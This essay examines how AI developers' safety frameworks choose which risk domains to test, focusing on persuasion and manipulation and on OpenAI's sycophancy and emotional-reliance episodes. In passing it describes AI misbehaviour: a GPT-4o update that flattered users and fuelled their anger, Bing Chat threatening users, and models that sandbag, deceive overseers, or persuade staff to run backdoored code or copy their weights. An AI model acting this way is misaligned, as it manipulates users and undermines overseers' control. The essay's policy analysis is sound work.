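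OpenAI's framework lists a "potential response" for each of these risk domains. If models sandbag, testers should find a way to draw out their real ability or assume a cautious upper estimate of it. For nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. For autonomous replication, the only response is to make it a Tracked Category. These entries are brief and bind OpenAI to little, but even such rough plans can make a test worth running, because a tester who finds something alarming has a written answer to what should happen next.

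OpenAI places nuclear weapons in this tier because it concludes that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. Basic design information is public, but much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests the refusals. Few people would doubt that the danger is severe, but it stays off the main list because it is hard to measure.

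OpenAI's Model Autonomy category had covered both autonomous replication and self-improvement. When OpenAI split the category, it promoted self-improvement as a distinct, plausible and possibly irremediable risk with tests of its own. It did not promote replication because it judged that the threat models were not yet mature enough.

Anthropic had dealt with the same danger in the opposite order. Its 2023 policy included a threshold for autonomous replication, partly because the company wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. In October 2024, it decided that reaching this level would not require stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. Anthropic had to correct a threshold it had set too low, but that seems a small drawback of having kept the danger under examination. A developer can therefore admit a domain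 provisionally, before the evidence is good, and change its mind later.

OpenAI did not include persuasion in either tier. It now addresses the risk through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

### Which domains the frameworks cover

The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison lists the threats in each of the twelve frameworks. Eleven cover chemical or biological weapons. Ten include cyberattacks, and an eleventh, from the company Cohere, covers malware. Six cover AI that automates AI research. Only two, from Google DeepMind and the chip maker NVIDIA, cover persuasion or manipulation.

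METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. NVIDIA's, one of the two that cover persuasion, is not among them. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's was therefore the only framework with capability thresholds that covered persuasion.

Coverage has since widened. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in February, includes thresholds for harmful manipulation, and xAI made manipulation one of its main risk domains in June. If the other frameworks have not changed on this point, four of the twelve now cover it. OpenAI (2026) also covers harmful manipulation, but in a separate document written to meet legal requirements. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

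The twelve companies' near-unanimity about biological weapons is weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not reach their conclusions independently. OpenAI borrowed from Meta's criteria and followed Anthropic's example in some of its reporting, and Anthropic consults other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. This exchange spreads good ideas quickly, but it can also spread omissions, since a company can justify leaving out a domain by pointing to competitors that also leave it out.

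### What Anthropic, Meta and xAI say about persuasion

Anthropic's reason for leaving persuasion out has changed. In a footnote to the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models and said it was consulting experts, but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Taken alone, this matches the step in the loop where missing evidence leads to missing plans. But the footnote also links to Anthropic's own research on measuring how persuasive its models are, so the company was gathering some evidence outside the policy.

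The same policy had a way to include a poorly understood danger. Anthropic had not settled on a threshold or safeguards for cyberattack either, but it put the capability on a list for "ongoing assessment" and committed to testing it before or after deployment, so that the results could help determine the threshold and safeguards. Cyberattack was the only entry on that list, though Anthropic could have added persuasion too.

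The July 2026 version has no such footnote. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, because it wants the framework to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Manipulation comes up only as something a misaligned model might do.

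These reasons for exclusion are quite different. Better studies could answer the objection that nobody understands persuasion well enough. To meet the 2026 standard, they would have to show that persuasion could cause harm on a global scale, and ordinary tests of whether a model changes people's minds are unlikely to show that. Anthropic now requires each of its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, to include its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, which at least gives it a regular occasion to defend the choice.

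Meta has widened its framework without adding persuasion. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it announced a new version that covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and, for the first time, loss of control. Meta also tests its models for ideological balance, but under its general safety policies. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on the first model assessed under the new version, places broader content safety and behaviour outside the framework's catastrophic risks, so a worrying result in those areas would not count towards its thresholds.

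xAI has moved furthest. In the first draft of its framework, from February, xAI (2025) named two broad categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. xAI's August 2025 version had the same two, and so did xAI's December 2025 version. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a model in April, includes an assessment of harmful manipulation next to those for weapons and cyberattack. By June, xAI (2026) listed harmful manipulation as one of four primary risk domains, and cited the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as the basis for the list.

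xAI's general rules apply to manipulation as they do to the other three domains. The company promises to evaluate each risk and to release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. But the June framework has a separate subsection on how xAI addresses weapons, loss of control and cyberattack, and none on manipulation. xAI describes filters for weapons requests and training against deception, but no safeguard specific to a model that manipulates people on a large scale. The domain has joined the list and gets tests, while the planned response is still mostly missing.

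## What happens to the evidence when nobody tests

xAI has at least begun to test for manipulation, so it will learn something about the danger before it has a plan for it. A developer that never runs such a test has only its first guess to go on. If the loop is right, that guess stays where it is however dangerous the models become. Economists have studied learners in this position since the 1970s, and their work supports the claim within limits.

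### How a learner gets stuck

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, analysed a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. The seller can learn how customers react to a price only by charging it, just as a gambler facing a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines with unknown odds, can learn a machine's odds only by playing it. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, report Rothschild's main finding that even a seller who prices optimally may never learn the true demand. Trying out prices reduces current profit, so at some point it can be rational to stop.

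Harrison and colleagues give a simple example of how learning stops. A seller knows that demand follows one of two patterns. If demand is steep, the share of customers who buy at price *p* is 1.4 − 0.9*p*. If it is flat, the share is 0.8 − 0.3*p*. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so a seller who charges 1 will sell to about half of all customers in either case and won't learn which pattern is true, even after a million customers.

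Suppose the most profitable price is about 0.78 if demand is steep and 1.33 if it is flat. A seller who thinks flat demand is twice as likely will calculate that 1 is the best price for the next customer, even though it is wrong in either case. Nothing that happens at that price can change the seller's belief, so the seller charges 1 forever. A developer that runs no test is in the same position, because it sees no result whether the model is dangerous or safe.

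Harrison and colleagues call this learning passive, because it happens only as a by-product of choices made for another purpose. Their remedy is to avoid prices at which the two demand patterns look alike, which lets a seller close in on the true pattern exponentially fast. Two modified versions of the usual pricing rule lose only a limited amount compared with a seller who already knew the demand, however many customers come. These results cover only sellers who face two possible demand patterns, but they suggest that a little deliberate testing can help a lot.

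Rothschild's seller is harder to help because the seller already counts the value of learning and may still stop learning, since later profits count for less than present ones. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that this result depends on discounting later profits, and cites a 1981 proof that the corresponding rule without discounting leads to the truth. A developer that cares mostly about its next release discounts the future steeply, so it is the kind of learner that stops early.

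*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a related trap in how organisations learn. It is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Learners repeat what went well and drop what went badly. A diner who has one bad meal at a good restaurant stays away and never finds out that it was bad luck, while a diner who has a good first meal at a bad restaurant returns and is soon disappointed. Learners therefore correct their overestimates but keep their underestimates. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias remains even when learners try the disfavoured option less often instead of giving it up.

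A developer that tests wherever the danger looks greatest will leave underestimates of risk uncorrected. If an early test exaggerates a danger, the developer tests again and discovers the mistake, but if an early test understates one, the developer moves on and the mistake remains.

Early tests can greatly underestimate what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several attempts. Enough people were interested in cybersecurity for someone to try again, but in a domain that developers had dropped after the first score, people would still believe the 5% figure.

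Denrell and March point out that learners who guard against this error by being slower to abandon disappointing options also persist longer with bad ones. A developer that keeps testing a domain after several reassuring results will spend some of its budget looking for dangers that don't exist.

### Two equal dangers, one of them tested

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its models can help novices make a virus, and a 10% chance that they can manipulate people on a damaging scale. In fact they can do both. The developer tests each new model for the virus ability only, using the imperfect test from the earlier example, which catches 70% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones. After each result it updates its estimate by Bayes' rule:

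new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if dangerous ÷ chance of this result if safe)

A 10% chance that a model is dangerous is odds of 1 to 9. If a test flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a flag multiplies those odds by 70/10, or 7, and a clean result multiplies them by 30/90, or a third. The test will probably miss about one of the first four dangerous models it is used on.

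| New model | Virus test | Estimate for virus | Estimate for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | flagged | 44% | 10% |
| 2 | clean | 21% | 10% |
| 3 | flagged | 64% | 10% |
| 4 | flagged | 93% | 10% |

With the costs in the earlier example, the safeguard was worth applying to every model once the chance of danger passed about 19%. The developer would therefore protect people from the virus risk starting with the first model, but never from manipulation. Someone who compared the two estimates after the fourth model would also conclude that manipulation is a much smaller danger, although the 93% estimate for the virus risk is based on four observations and the 10% estimate for manipulation is based on none.

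If both dangers had been absent, two clean tests would have lowered the virus estimate to about 1%. Manipulation, still at 10%, would then look like the larger danger, and a developer that tests wherever the estimate is highest would switch to it. Neglect is therefore most persistent when the tested domain keeps looking dangerous, which is roughly the situation of developers who cannot rule out biological or cyber capabilities in their models.

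An estimate can rise without tests because people know that models improve. The example keeps it fixed by assuming that all four models have the same abilities. If each new model had a one in ten chance of gaining the ability to manipulate, a developer should raise its estimate from 10% for the first model to 19%, 27% and 34% for the next three, even without testing. It would have reason to apply the safeguard by the second or third. Developers came to plan for biological weapons in much this way. The estimate stays fixed only if nobody does this reasoning either, and a neglected domain may well lack the people to do it.

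### The argument against waiting for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policymakers who demand strong evidence before regulating will systematically neglect some risks, because researchers do not study all risks equally well. Some harms are easier to measure than others. For example, it is fairly easy to catch a model making an openly hostile remark about a group of people and train it to stop, but the model's subtler prejudices survive the training. Existing tests can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many benchmarks of harmlessness mostly reflect a model's general capability, so a long list of safety benchmarks may cover fewer dangers than it seems to.

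The people who produce the evidence have interests and blind spots too. Most AI researchers live in a handful of countries, and fairness work that suits the United States may overlook caste in India. Casper and colleagues reproduce a count of the values in 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. Technical performance appeared far more often than users' rights and ethical principles. Companies also choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

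Casper and colleagues support their argument with the histories of tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, they write, industry promoted biased science and insisted that the evidence was not yet good enough to act on. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later rejected the strategy he had helped to run and called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

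These cases fit the loop only in part. The tobacco industry succeeded by casting doubt on existing studies of smoking, so the delay came between evidence and action. The ozone layer and global warming contradict the loop, because scientists predicted the damage first and the prediction led them to look for it. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A critic could list feared harms that never came, and nobody could tell from either list how often early warnings are right.

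The reply is that acting without evidence has drawbacks too. A 2024 article by seventeen researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, calls for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not act on estimates of the probability of disaster from very advanced AI, because there is no past data to check them against. If policymakers act on a wrong estimate, people lose useful products, and a rule may stay in force after the fear that led to it has passed.

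Casper and colleagues grant that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Process rules govern how a developer works, for instance by requiring it to assess and document risks, so they produce the missing evidence. This answers most of the reply. But Casper and colleagues are too quick to treat the burden of process rules as slight. Registering a model is only paperwork, but a serious risk assessment in every domain would take staff and time from the few domains that developers now test well.

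Casper and colleagues clearly state the loop's step from missing evidence to missing plans, but for governments rather than developers. They also state a version of the step from missing tests to missing evidence, arguing that postponing transparency rules makes the information harder to gather. They do not discuss the step from missing plans to missing tests.

Casper and colleagues describe a reason why a developer might prefer not to test for a danger. Companies have lost lawsuits after their own documents showed that they had discussed a danger, as Ford did in *Grimshaw v. Ford*, and common legal advice warns employees against putting hazards in writing. The value-of-information formula assumes that a developer can ignore a result without penalty, but once a court can read the result, ignoring it is expensive. For a developer with no planned response, a worrying score on file could be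 worse than no score. They name no AI developer that skipped a test for this reason.

### Evidence that appears without tests

Without tests, people can still learn about dangers from complaints, misuse investigations, lawsuits and accidents. If this evidence were good enough, skipping a test would only delay learning, but its quality depends on how likely people are to notice the harm.

A year without incidents should update a belief by the same rule as a test result. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of causing a widely noticed incident within a year, and a safe model has none. A year without incidents then lowers the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If the harm is so slow and scattered that there is only a 5% chance of anyone noticing it that year, the estimate falls only to 9.5%. People easily treat the two years as equally reassuring.

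A record without incidents can also mislead people about the risk of sudden disasters. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the fatal tenth in 1986. If one launch in 25 ended in disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen about 69% of the time. Incident records are therefore poor evidence about rare catastrophes, though they are good evidence about frequent, visible harms.

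The main difficulty with slow harms is finding the cause. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's million users would withdraw from their friends in a given year anyway, and the chatbot raises this to 1.1%. It has isolated 1,000 more people. But there are now 11,000 isolated users, and for any one of them the odds are ten to one that the chatbot was not responsible, so none of them could persuade a court that it probably was. Only a test that compares users with similar people who do not use the chatbot would reveal the 1,000 extra cases.

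Misuse investigators look for accounts that break the rules, such as a network that spreads propaganda, so they miss harm to a lonely person who talks to a chatbot all night without breaking any. Users complain about what they dislike, and people often enjoy flattery, so complaints often miss the harm it does.

### The sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

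Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experts chatted with the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one in ordinary use. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

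The tests that did exist gave the wrong signal. The automated scores looked good and the trial users liked the new version. Some of the experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the scores and the user feedback. User approval was an especially bad guide because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped to make the model more agreeable. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

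OpenAI's sycophancy episode supports the claim that an untested danger leaves decision-makers with no evidence to weigh. Without a score for sycophancy, the people who had noticed it could offer only their impressions. But the episode does not show that OpenAI skipped the test because it had no planned response. OpenAI could have withheld the update, and reversing it took about a day. It also tested for hallucination and deception at the time, but used the results mainly to track progress and did not let them block a launch. So at least one developer runs some tests that are not tied to a decision.

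OpenAI soon promised to add sycophancy to its deployment tests and to let problems of behaviour block a launch, even on the basis of qualitative signals. In August, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported scores on a test with conversations like those of real users. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The company had also used sycophancy scores in training GPT-5 to reduce the behaviour, so measuring sycophancy helped reduce it as well as provide evidence about it.

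Sycophancy was unusually easy to notice because the model changed within days, and a huge number of people had used the old version the week before. If the same change had happened gradually over two years, they would have had nothing to compare it with.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Although it had early signs, OpenAI took much longer to test for emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to a chatbot at the expense of other people or daily life. Quartz reported that during the testing described in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), one user told the model, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said such cases appeared benign but needed further investigation.

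In its account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it was researching emotional reliance in May 2025 but had not made it part of its pre-release checks. In August the GPT-5 system card still had no benchmark for it. OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency was hard to measure, partly because cases seemed to be rare, and that it was consulting clinicians on definitions and methods. Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) cited "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises and acknowledged that the model's safeguards could weaken over long conversations.

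When OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October, it added tests for emotional reliance and for other mental-health emergencies such as psychosis. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its main set of difficult conversations already had eleven categories of disallowed content, covering hate, harassment, personal data, sexual content, extremism, illegal activity and self-harm. OpenAI also ran the new tests on the version of GPT-5 it had been offering since August. That version's replies stayed within the policy on emotional reliance 50.7% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the updated model. On mental health the figures were 27.3% and 92.6%.

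OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores do not mean that half of ordinary replies were harmful. But the weakness existed in August, and the company had no test that could find it. OpenAI published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) on 27 October, more than fourteen months after the first signs, and announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

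The same post estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in spring. Signs this rare are hard to detect in real conversations. Out of 100,000 users, 150 would show them. A detector that caught 90% of those users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 135 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. OpenAI therefore also relies on difficult test conversations. These tests need careful design too, because attachment builds up gradually. *Clinical Assessment of Psychological Safety Across GPT Model Generations* describes dependency as emerging over the turns of a conversation, so a test of single replies would probably miss it.

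This history fits the loop better than the sycophancy episode does. For more than a year, OpenAI's release tests did not cover a known concern, and its account of why it acted begins with people in crisis. But it attributed the delay to the difficulty of measurement and to other priorities, and again did not mention the lack of a planned response. Once it defined the problem and began measuring it, it developed a response within months.

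Families, doctors and journalists notice people in crisis. But if a chatbot gradually changes someone's political views or spending, that person may feel well and think the new opinions are their own. Complaints and incidents are therefore likely to be less informative about persuasion than they were about emotional reliance, and most evidence on persuasion will have to come from controlled studies.

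## Persuasion and manipulation in the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), made persuasion one of four risk domains to track, along with cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to test its models' persuasiveness in controlled studies and to hold back any model that proved too persuasive. Sixteen months after publishing the framework, it dropped persuasion from the tracked domains.

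### What OpenAI tracked in 2023

Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long conversation with one voter or a highly polished podcast. OpenAI worried that a model able to match that effort would make strong persuasion almost free, so it defined each level of risk by the kind of human persuasion a model could equal.

| Level | What the model can match | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
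|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and change little |
| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical stranger | It would help biased journalism, voter drives and ordinary scams, like a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | No human equivalent: the model can get almost anyone to act against their own interest | It could be used to control states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

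The gap between Medium and High is very wide. OpenAI did not define a country-wide change agent, but presumably meant someone like the leader of a national movement. It set no level between that person and a competent newspaper columnist. It acknowledged that all its levels were speculative because the study of catastrophic risk from AI had barely begun.

OpenAI's persuasion category also included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over access or information. For example, it would have covered a model that talked an engineer into leaking a password.

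OpenAI rated each model with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and would develop a model further only if that rating was High or lower. A model rated High without safeguards also needed stronger security against theft.

One of the two example scenarios in OpenAI's framework concerns persuasion. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, reports that a newly trained model is High risk. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, and the release stops. The company tightens security against thieves, who "would likely include foreign disinformation groups". The team then proposes safeguards, the company's leadership approves them, and the board can object. OpenAI releases the model only after repeated tests, confirmed by an outside audit, show that its risk is back to Medium.

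Persuasion therefore had a planned response from the start, but it was thin, and its only firm part was the delay. The scenario included no safeguard that would make a model less persuasive. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI listed general measures, such as limiting a model to trusted users, training it to refuse, and removing material from its training data.

### The tests and GPT-4o's rating

To show how the ratings would work, OpenAI printed a sample scorecard with placeholder results. It listed nine checks for persuasion.

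Two of the checks measured opinions. Testers would compare political articles written by the model with articles written by people, and long-running chats with a digital "friend" that was a model with chats where the friend was a real person. Two more measured behaviour, namely whether people gave money to a charity or installed a browser extension. Four tested deception: whether the model could write a phishing email that got employees to enter their passwords, slip a subtly dangerous research proposal past a biology laboratory, talk OpenAI's own staff into running code with a hidden backdoor, or persuade them to copy the model's weights. The last check relied on monitoring rather than an experiment, with OpenAI tracking how many users were using the model for political persuasion and whether any electoral campaign relied on it.

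Most of these checks need human participants, and the "friend" study would need them for a long time. OpenAI also meant to test the worst case it knew of, which could mean a model fine-tuned for the particular misuse, without safeguards.

In the system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion, which it defined as about as persuasive as ordinary human writing or conversation. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI would release a model, so the rating did not affect the release.

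No later model seems to have triggered the rule either. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it wrote that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the tracked areas, which still included persuasion. The company had a planned response and test results, but no result had yet come near the threshold for that response.

### The removal in April 2025

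OpenAI explained in one paragraph why it dropped persuasion from its framework. It wrote that the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

OpenAI still addresses persuasion in other ways. It prohibits using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, forbids using them to manipulate political views. It investigates misuse, including influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It has promised to keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models. It also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets standards for recording where media came from, and it supported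 bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

Provenance records can expose a fake photograph or a cloned voice, but they do little about a chatbot that persuades someone over several weeks, because that person already knows the words come from a machine.

Monitoring of misuse is the only one of the nine checks on the 2023 scorecard that OpenAI clearly kept. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that the company would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. A promise to keep studying the subject is much weaker than a test at each release, because a study has no deadline and its results can't delay a release.

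The tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance that OpenAI added later in 2025 measure how a model treats its users when nobody has asked it to manipulate them. They don't replace the dropped checks, which were meant to measure how much a model could influence people if someone asked it to, as a propagandist or fraudster might.

Parts of the old category survived under other names. Social engineering appears in the definition of long-range autonomy, one of the new Research Categories, as something a model may need to do to complete an attack. Another Research Category, undermining safeguards, includes deception of the model's overseers. OpenAI completely removed the part about using a model to change what the public believes and does.

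### Why persuasion is on neither list

The stated reason could mean either that persuasion cannot cause harm on the required scale, or that it can but fails a different criterion, most likely the one that excludes harms that are both slow and repairable.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, took the second view in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He could find no technical explanation except the rule on slow and repairable harms. OpenAI's remark about societal solutions fits his reading, since a society needs time to respond.

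But the Research Categories point towards the first reading, because a severe danger that failed the main criteria only by being slow would still belong there. OpenAI may have left persuasion off both lists because it thought persuasion had no real potential for severe harm, or because it did not want to do the work that the second list requires. It is unclear from the document which explanation is right.

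If OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories because the harms were not severe enough, it is odd that its severity threshold had barely changed. In 2023 it defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". The 2025 definition kept the dollar figure and changed "many" to thousands. Under the 2023 definition, OpenAI had described its four categories, including persuasion, as the minimal set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, so the company then thought that some plausible catastrophes would involve persuasion.

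OpenAI has not published what changed its mind about persuasion. Its paragraph on the subject cites no results from persuasion tests. The 2023 framework required anyone proposing a change to send the Safety Advisory Group a summary of the evidence for and against it. OpenAI may have such a summary internally, but without seeing it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company learned that persuasion was less dangerous than it had feared or only changed its criteria for which risks to count.

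### Critics and defenders

Mowshowitz accepted much of the reorganisation, including the demotion of nuclear weapons to a Research Category, and he thought it fair to leave out harms that people can deal with after they start. But he had considered persuasion one of the best features of the 2023 version and wanted it back.

Mowshowitz's main argument is that societies fix slow harms when people notice them and demand a remedy, but a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that there is nothing to fix. At the Critical level, it could convince them that it is not dangerous at all. He thinks this problem starts well below that level.

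The argument is strong for a model at the Critical level, since a harm that removes people's wish to stop it is hard to call repairable. It is weaker at lower levels. A model as persuasive as a gifted politician would still face rival politicians, journalists and millions of people who never talked to it, and people sometimes turn against leaders who once convinced them. Whether there is a dangerous range between these two levels is partly an empirical question, which is a reason to keep measuring models' persuasive ability.

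Mowshowitz also argues that a preparedness framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems. By his own estimates, persuasion risk was still at an early stage. He rated a November 2023 version of GPT-4 at about 1.5 for persuasion on a scale where 1 is Low and 4 is Critical, his lowest rating among the five areas he assessed.

Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other policy institutes, also told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. This is an objection to the framework's threshold for harm. However carefully OpenAI applies the framework, it leaves out harms that ruin some lives without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

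Oren Etzioni, founder of a non-profit that made tools against AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether the company was just chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies giving a risk lower priority as their systems begin to approach it. GPT-4o's Medium rating partly supports her concern, although it was well below High.

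Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe made a comment that was more descriptive than critical, though he is sometimes counted among the critics. He said that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its usage rules, and that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics.

The best defence came from the unnamed safety researcher, who does not work for OpenAI. He found it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because it is hard to test for before release and because persuasion is vaguer than a weapon and less clearly harmful. Teachers, doctors and charities persuade people every day, whereas hardly anyone needs help making nerve gas. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A threshold based only on persuasive ability could therefore stop a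 model that does a great deal of good.

That is a good reason to define the threshold by harm, but it does not justify having no threshold. Google DeepMind responded by writing one for harmful manipulation.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Roughly, a model reaches it if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, labels this threshold "exploratory", presumably because Google expects to revise it. It deserves less weight than the company's thresholds for weapons or cyberattack.

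Google also asks for relatively light security against theft at this level, reasoning that manipulation does its damage slowly and that society has defences against it. OpenAI leaves persuasion out of its framework for similar reasons, but Google still keeps a threshold for manipulation.

The value-of-information calculation supports Google's position on this point. As the earlier example showed, a test is worth more when less of the harm happens before a response is ready. Slow-developing harm is therefore a reason to keep testing, even if preparing the response can wait.

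Light security is harder to justify, because a thief who copies a manipulative model can run it without filters and ignore the terms of service. The only remaining defense is society's own resistance, which a good enough manipulator weakens if Mowshowitz is right. OpenAI's 2023 scenario, by contrast, named foreign disinformation groups as the likely thieves and included tighter security in the response. A stolen model that is only slightly more persuasive than existing propaganda would probably do limited damage, so the disagreement over security matters most for models well above the threshold.

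### Whether the loop explains the removal

In the loop, a domain goes untested because nobody has planned a response. OpenAI, by contrast, planned its response to persuasion first, at a time when it called its own levels speculative, then tested the domain and later dropped it. Neither a missing plan nor missing evidence can explain that decision. OpenAI's stated reason was a judgement about the kind of harm, which it could have made however many tests it had run.

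A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. The planned response began only at High, and OpenAI's models were at Medium or below, so in practice no likely result would have changed a release. In 2025 OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from the whole framework, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work. A team that asks only whether the next score could change the next release would see little point in continuing to test.

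In the earlier example, a prepared response saved 65 for each dangerous model caught, so a perfect test costing 1 was worth running if the chance of danger was above about 1.5%. Studies with human participants cost more, and one costing 5 is worth running only if the chance is above about 8%. If OpenAI thought its next model had a 2% chance of reaching High, skipping the expensive study was sound.

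That reasoning supports skipping a study for one release, but not deleting the threshold, which takes almost no effort to keep and which the company can use to decide when to start testing again. A developer could have tested persuasion on a slower schedule, with a low-effort automated check at each release and a study with human participants once a year, roughly as OpenAI already does for its tracked domains.

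Self-reinforcing neglect fits what followed OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework better than it fits the removal itself. Without a threshold, OpenAI has no obligation to test its new models for persuasion. It says it reviews its list of risks periodically or when it learns "significant new information", but if it has stopped testing, it will have to get much of that information from elsewhere. Mowshowitz noticed that the 2023 version also had a standing process for finding "unknown unknowns", or dangers missing from the list, and told the Preparedness team to make the case for adding them. The 2025 version no longer mentions this process.

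Persuasion has not returned to OpenAI's framework since. The loop would produce this result, but so would OpenAI having been right about severity, so persuasion's absence cannot show which explanation is true. Google's decision is more informative. In the months after OpenAI decided to exclude persuasion, Google decided to include manipulation in its own framework and supported that decision with its own research on human participants, so thin evidence did not force either company's choice.

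### Other explanations

The anonymous researcher's explanation was that persuasion is hard to measure, and the 2023 levels show why. An experiment can compare a model's article with a newspaper op-ed, but it can't compare a model with a country-wide change agent, because such people are rare and work over years on whole populations. To test for the Critical level, researchers would have to try to make people act against their own interests. OpenAI could measure Medium, but it had no obvious way to measure High, the level at which all its planned responses began.

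The difficulty of measuring persuasion probably made OpenAI less inclined to keep it as a category, without being the deciding factor. OpenAI did not give measurement as its reason for dropping persuasion, and it had just created a category for dangers that nobody could yet measure rigorously. If measurement had been the main obstacle, persuasion would have fit naturally in that new category.

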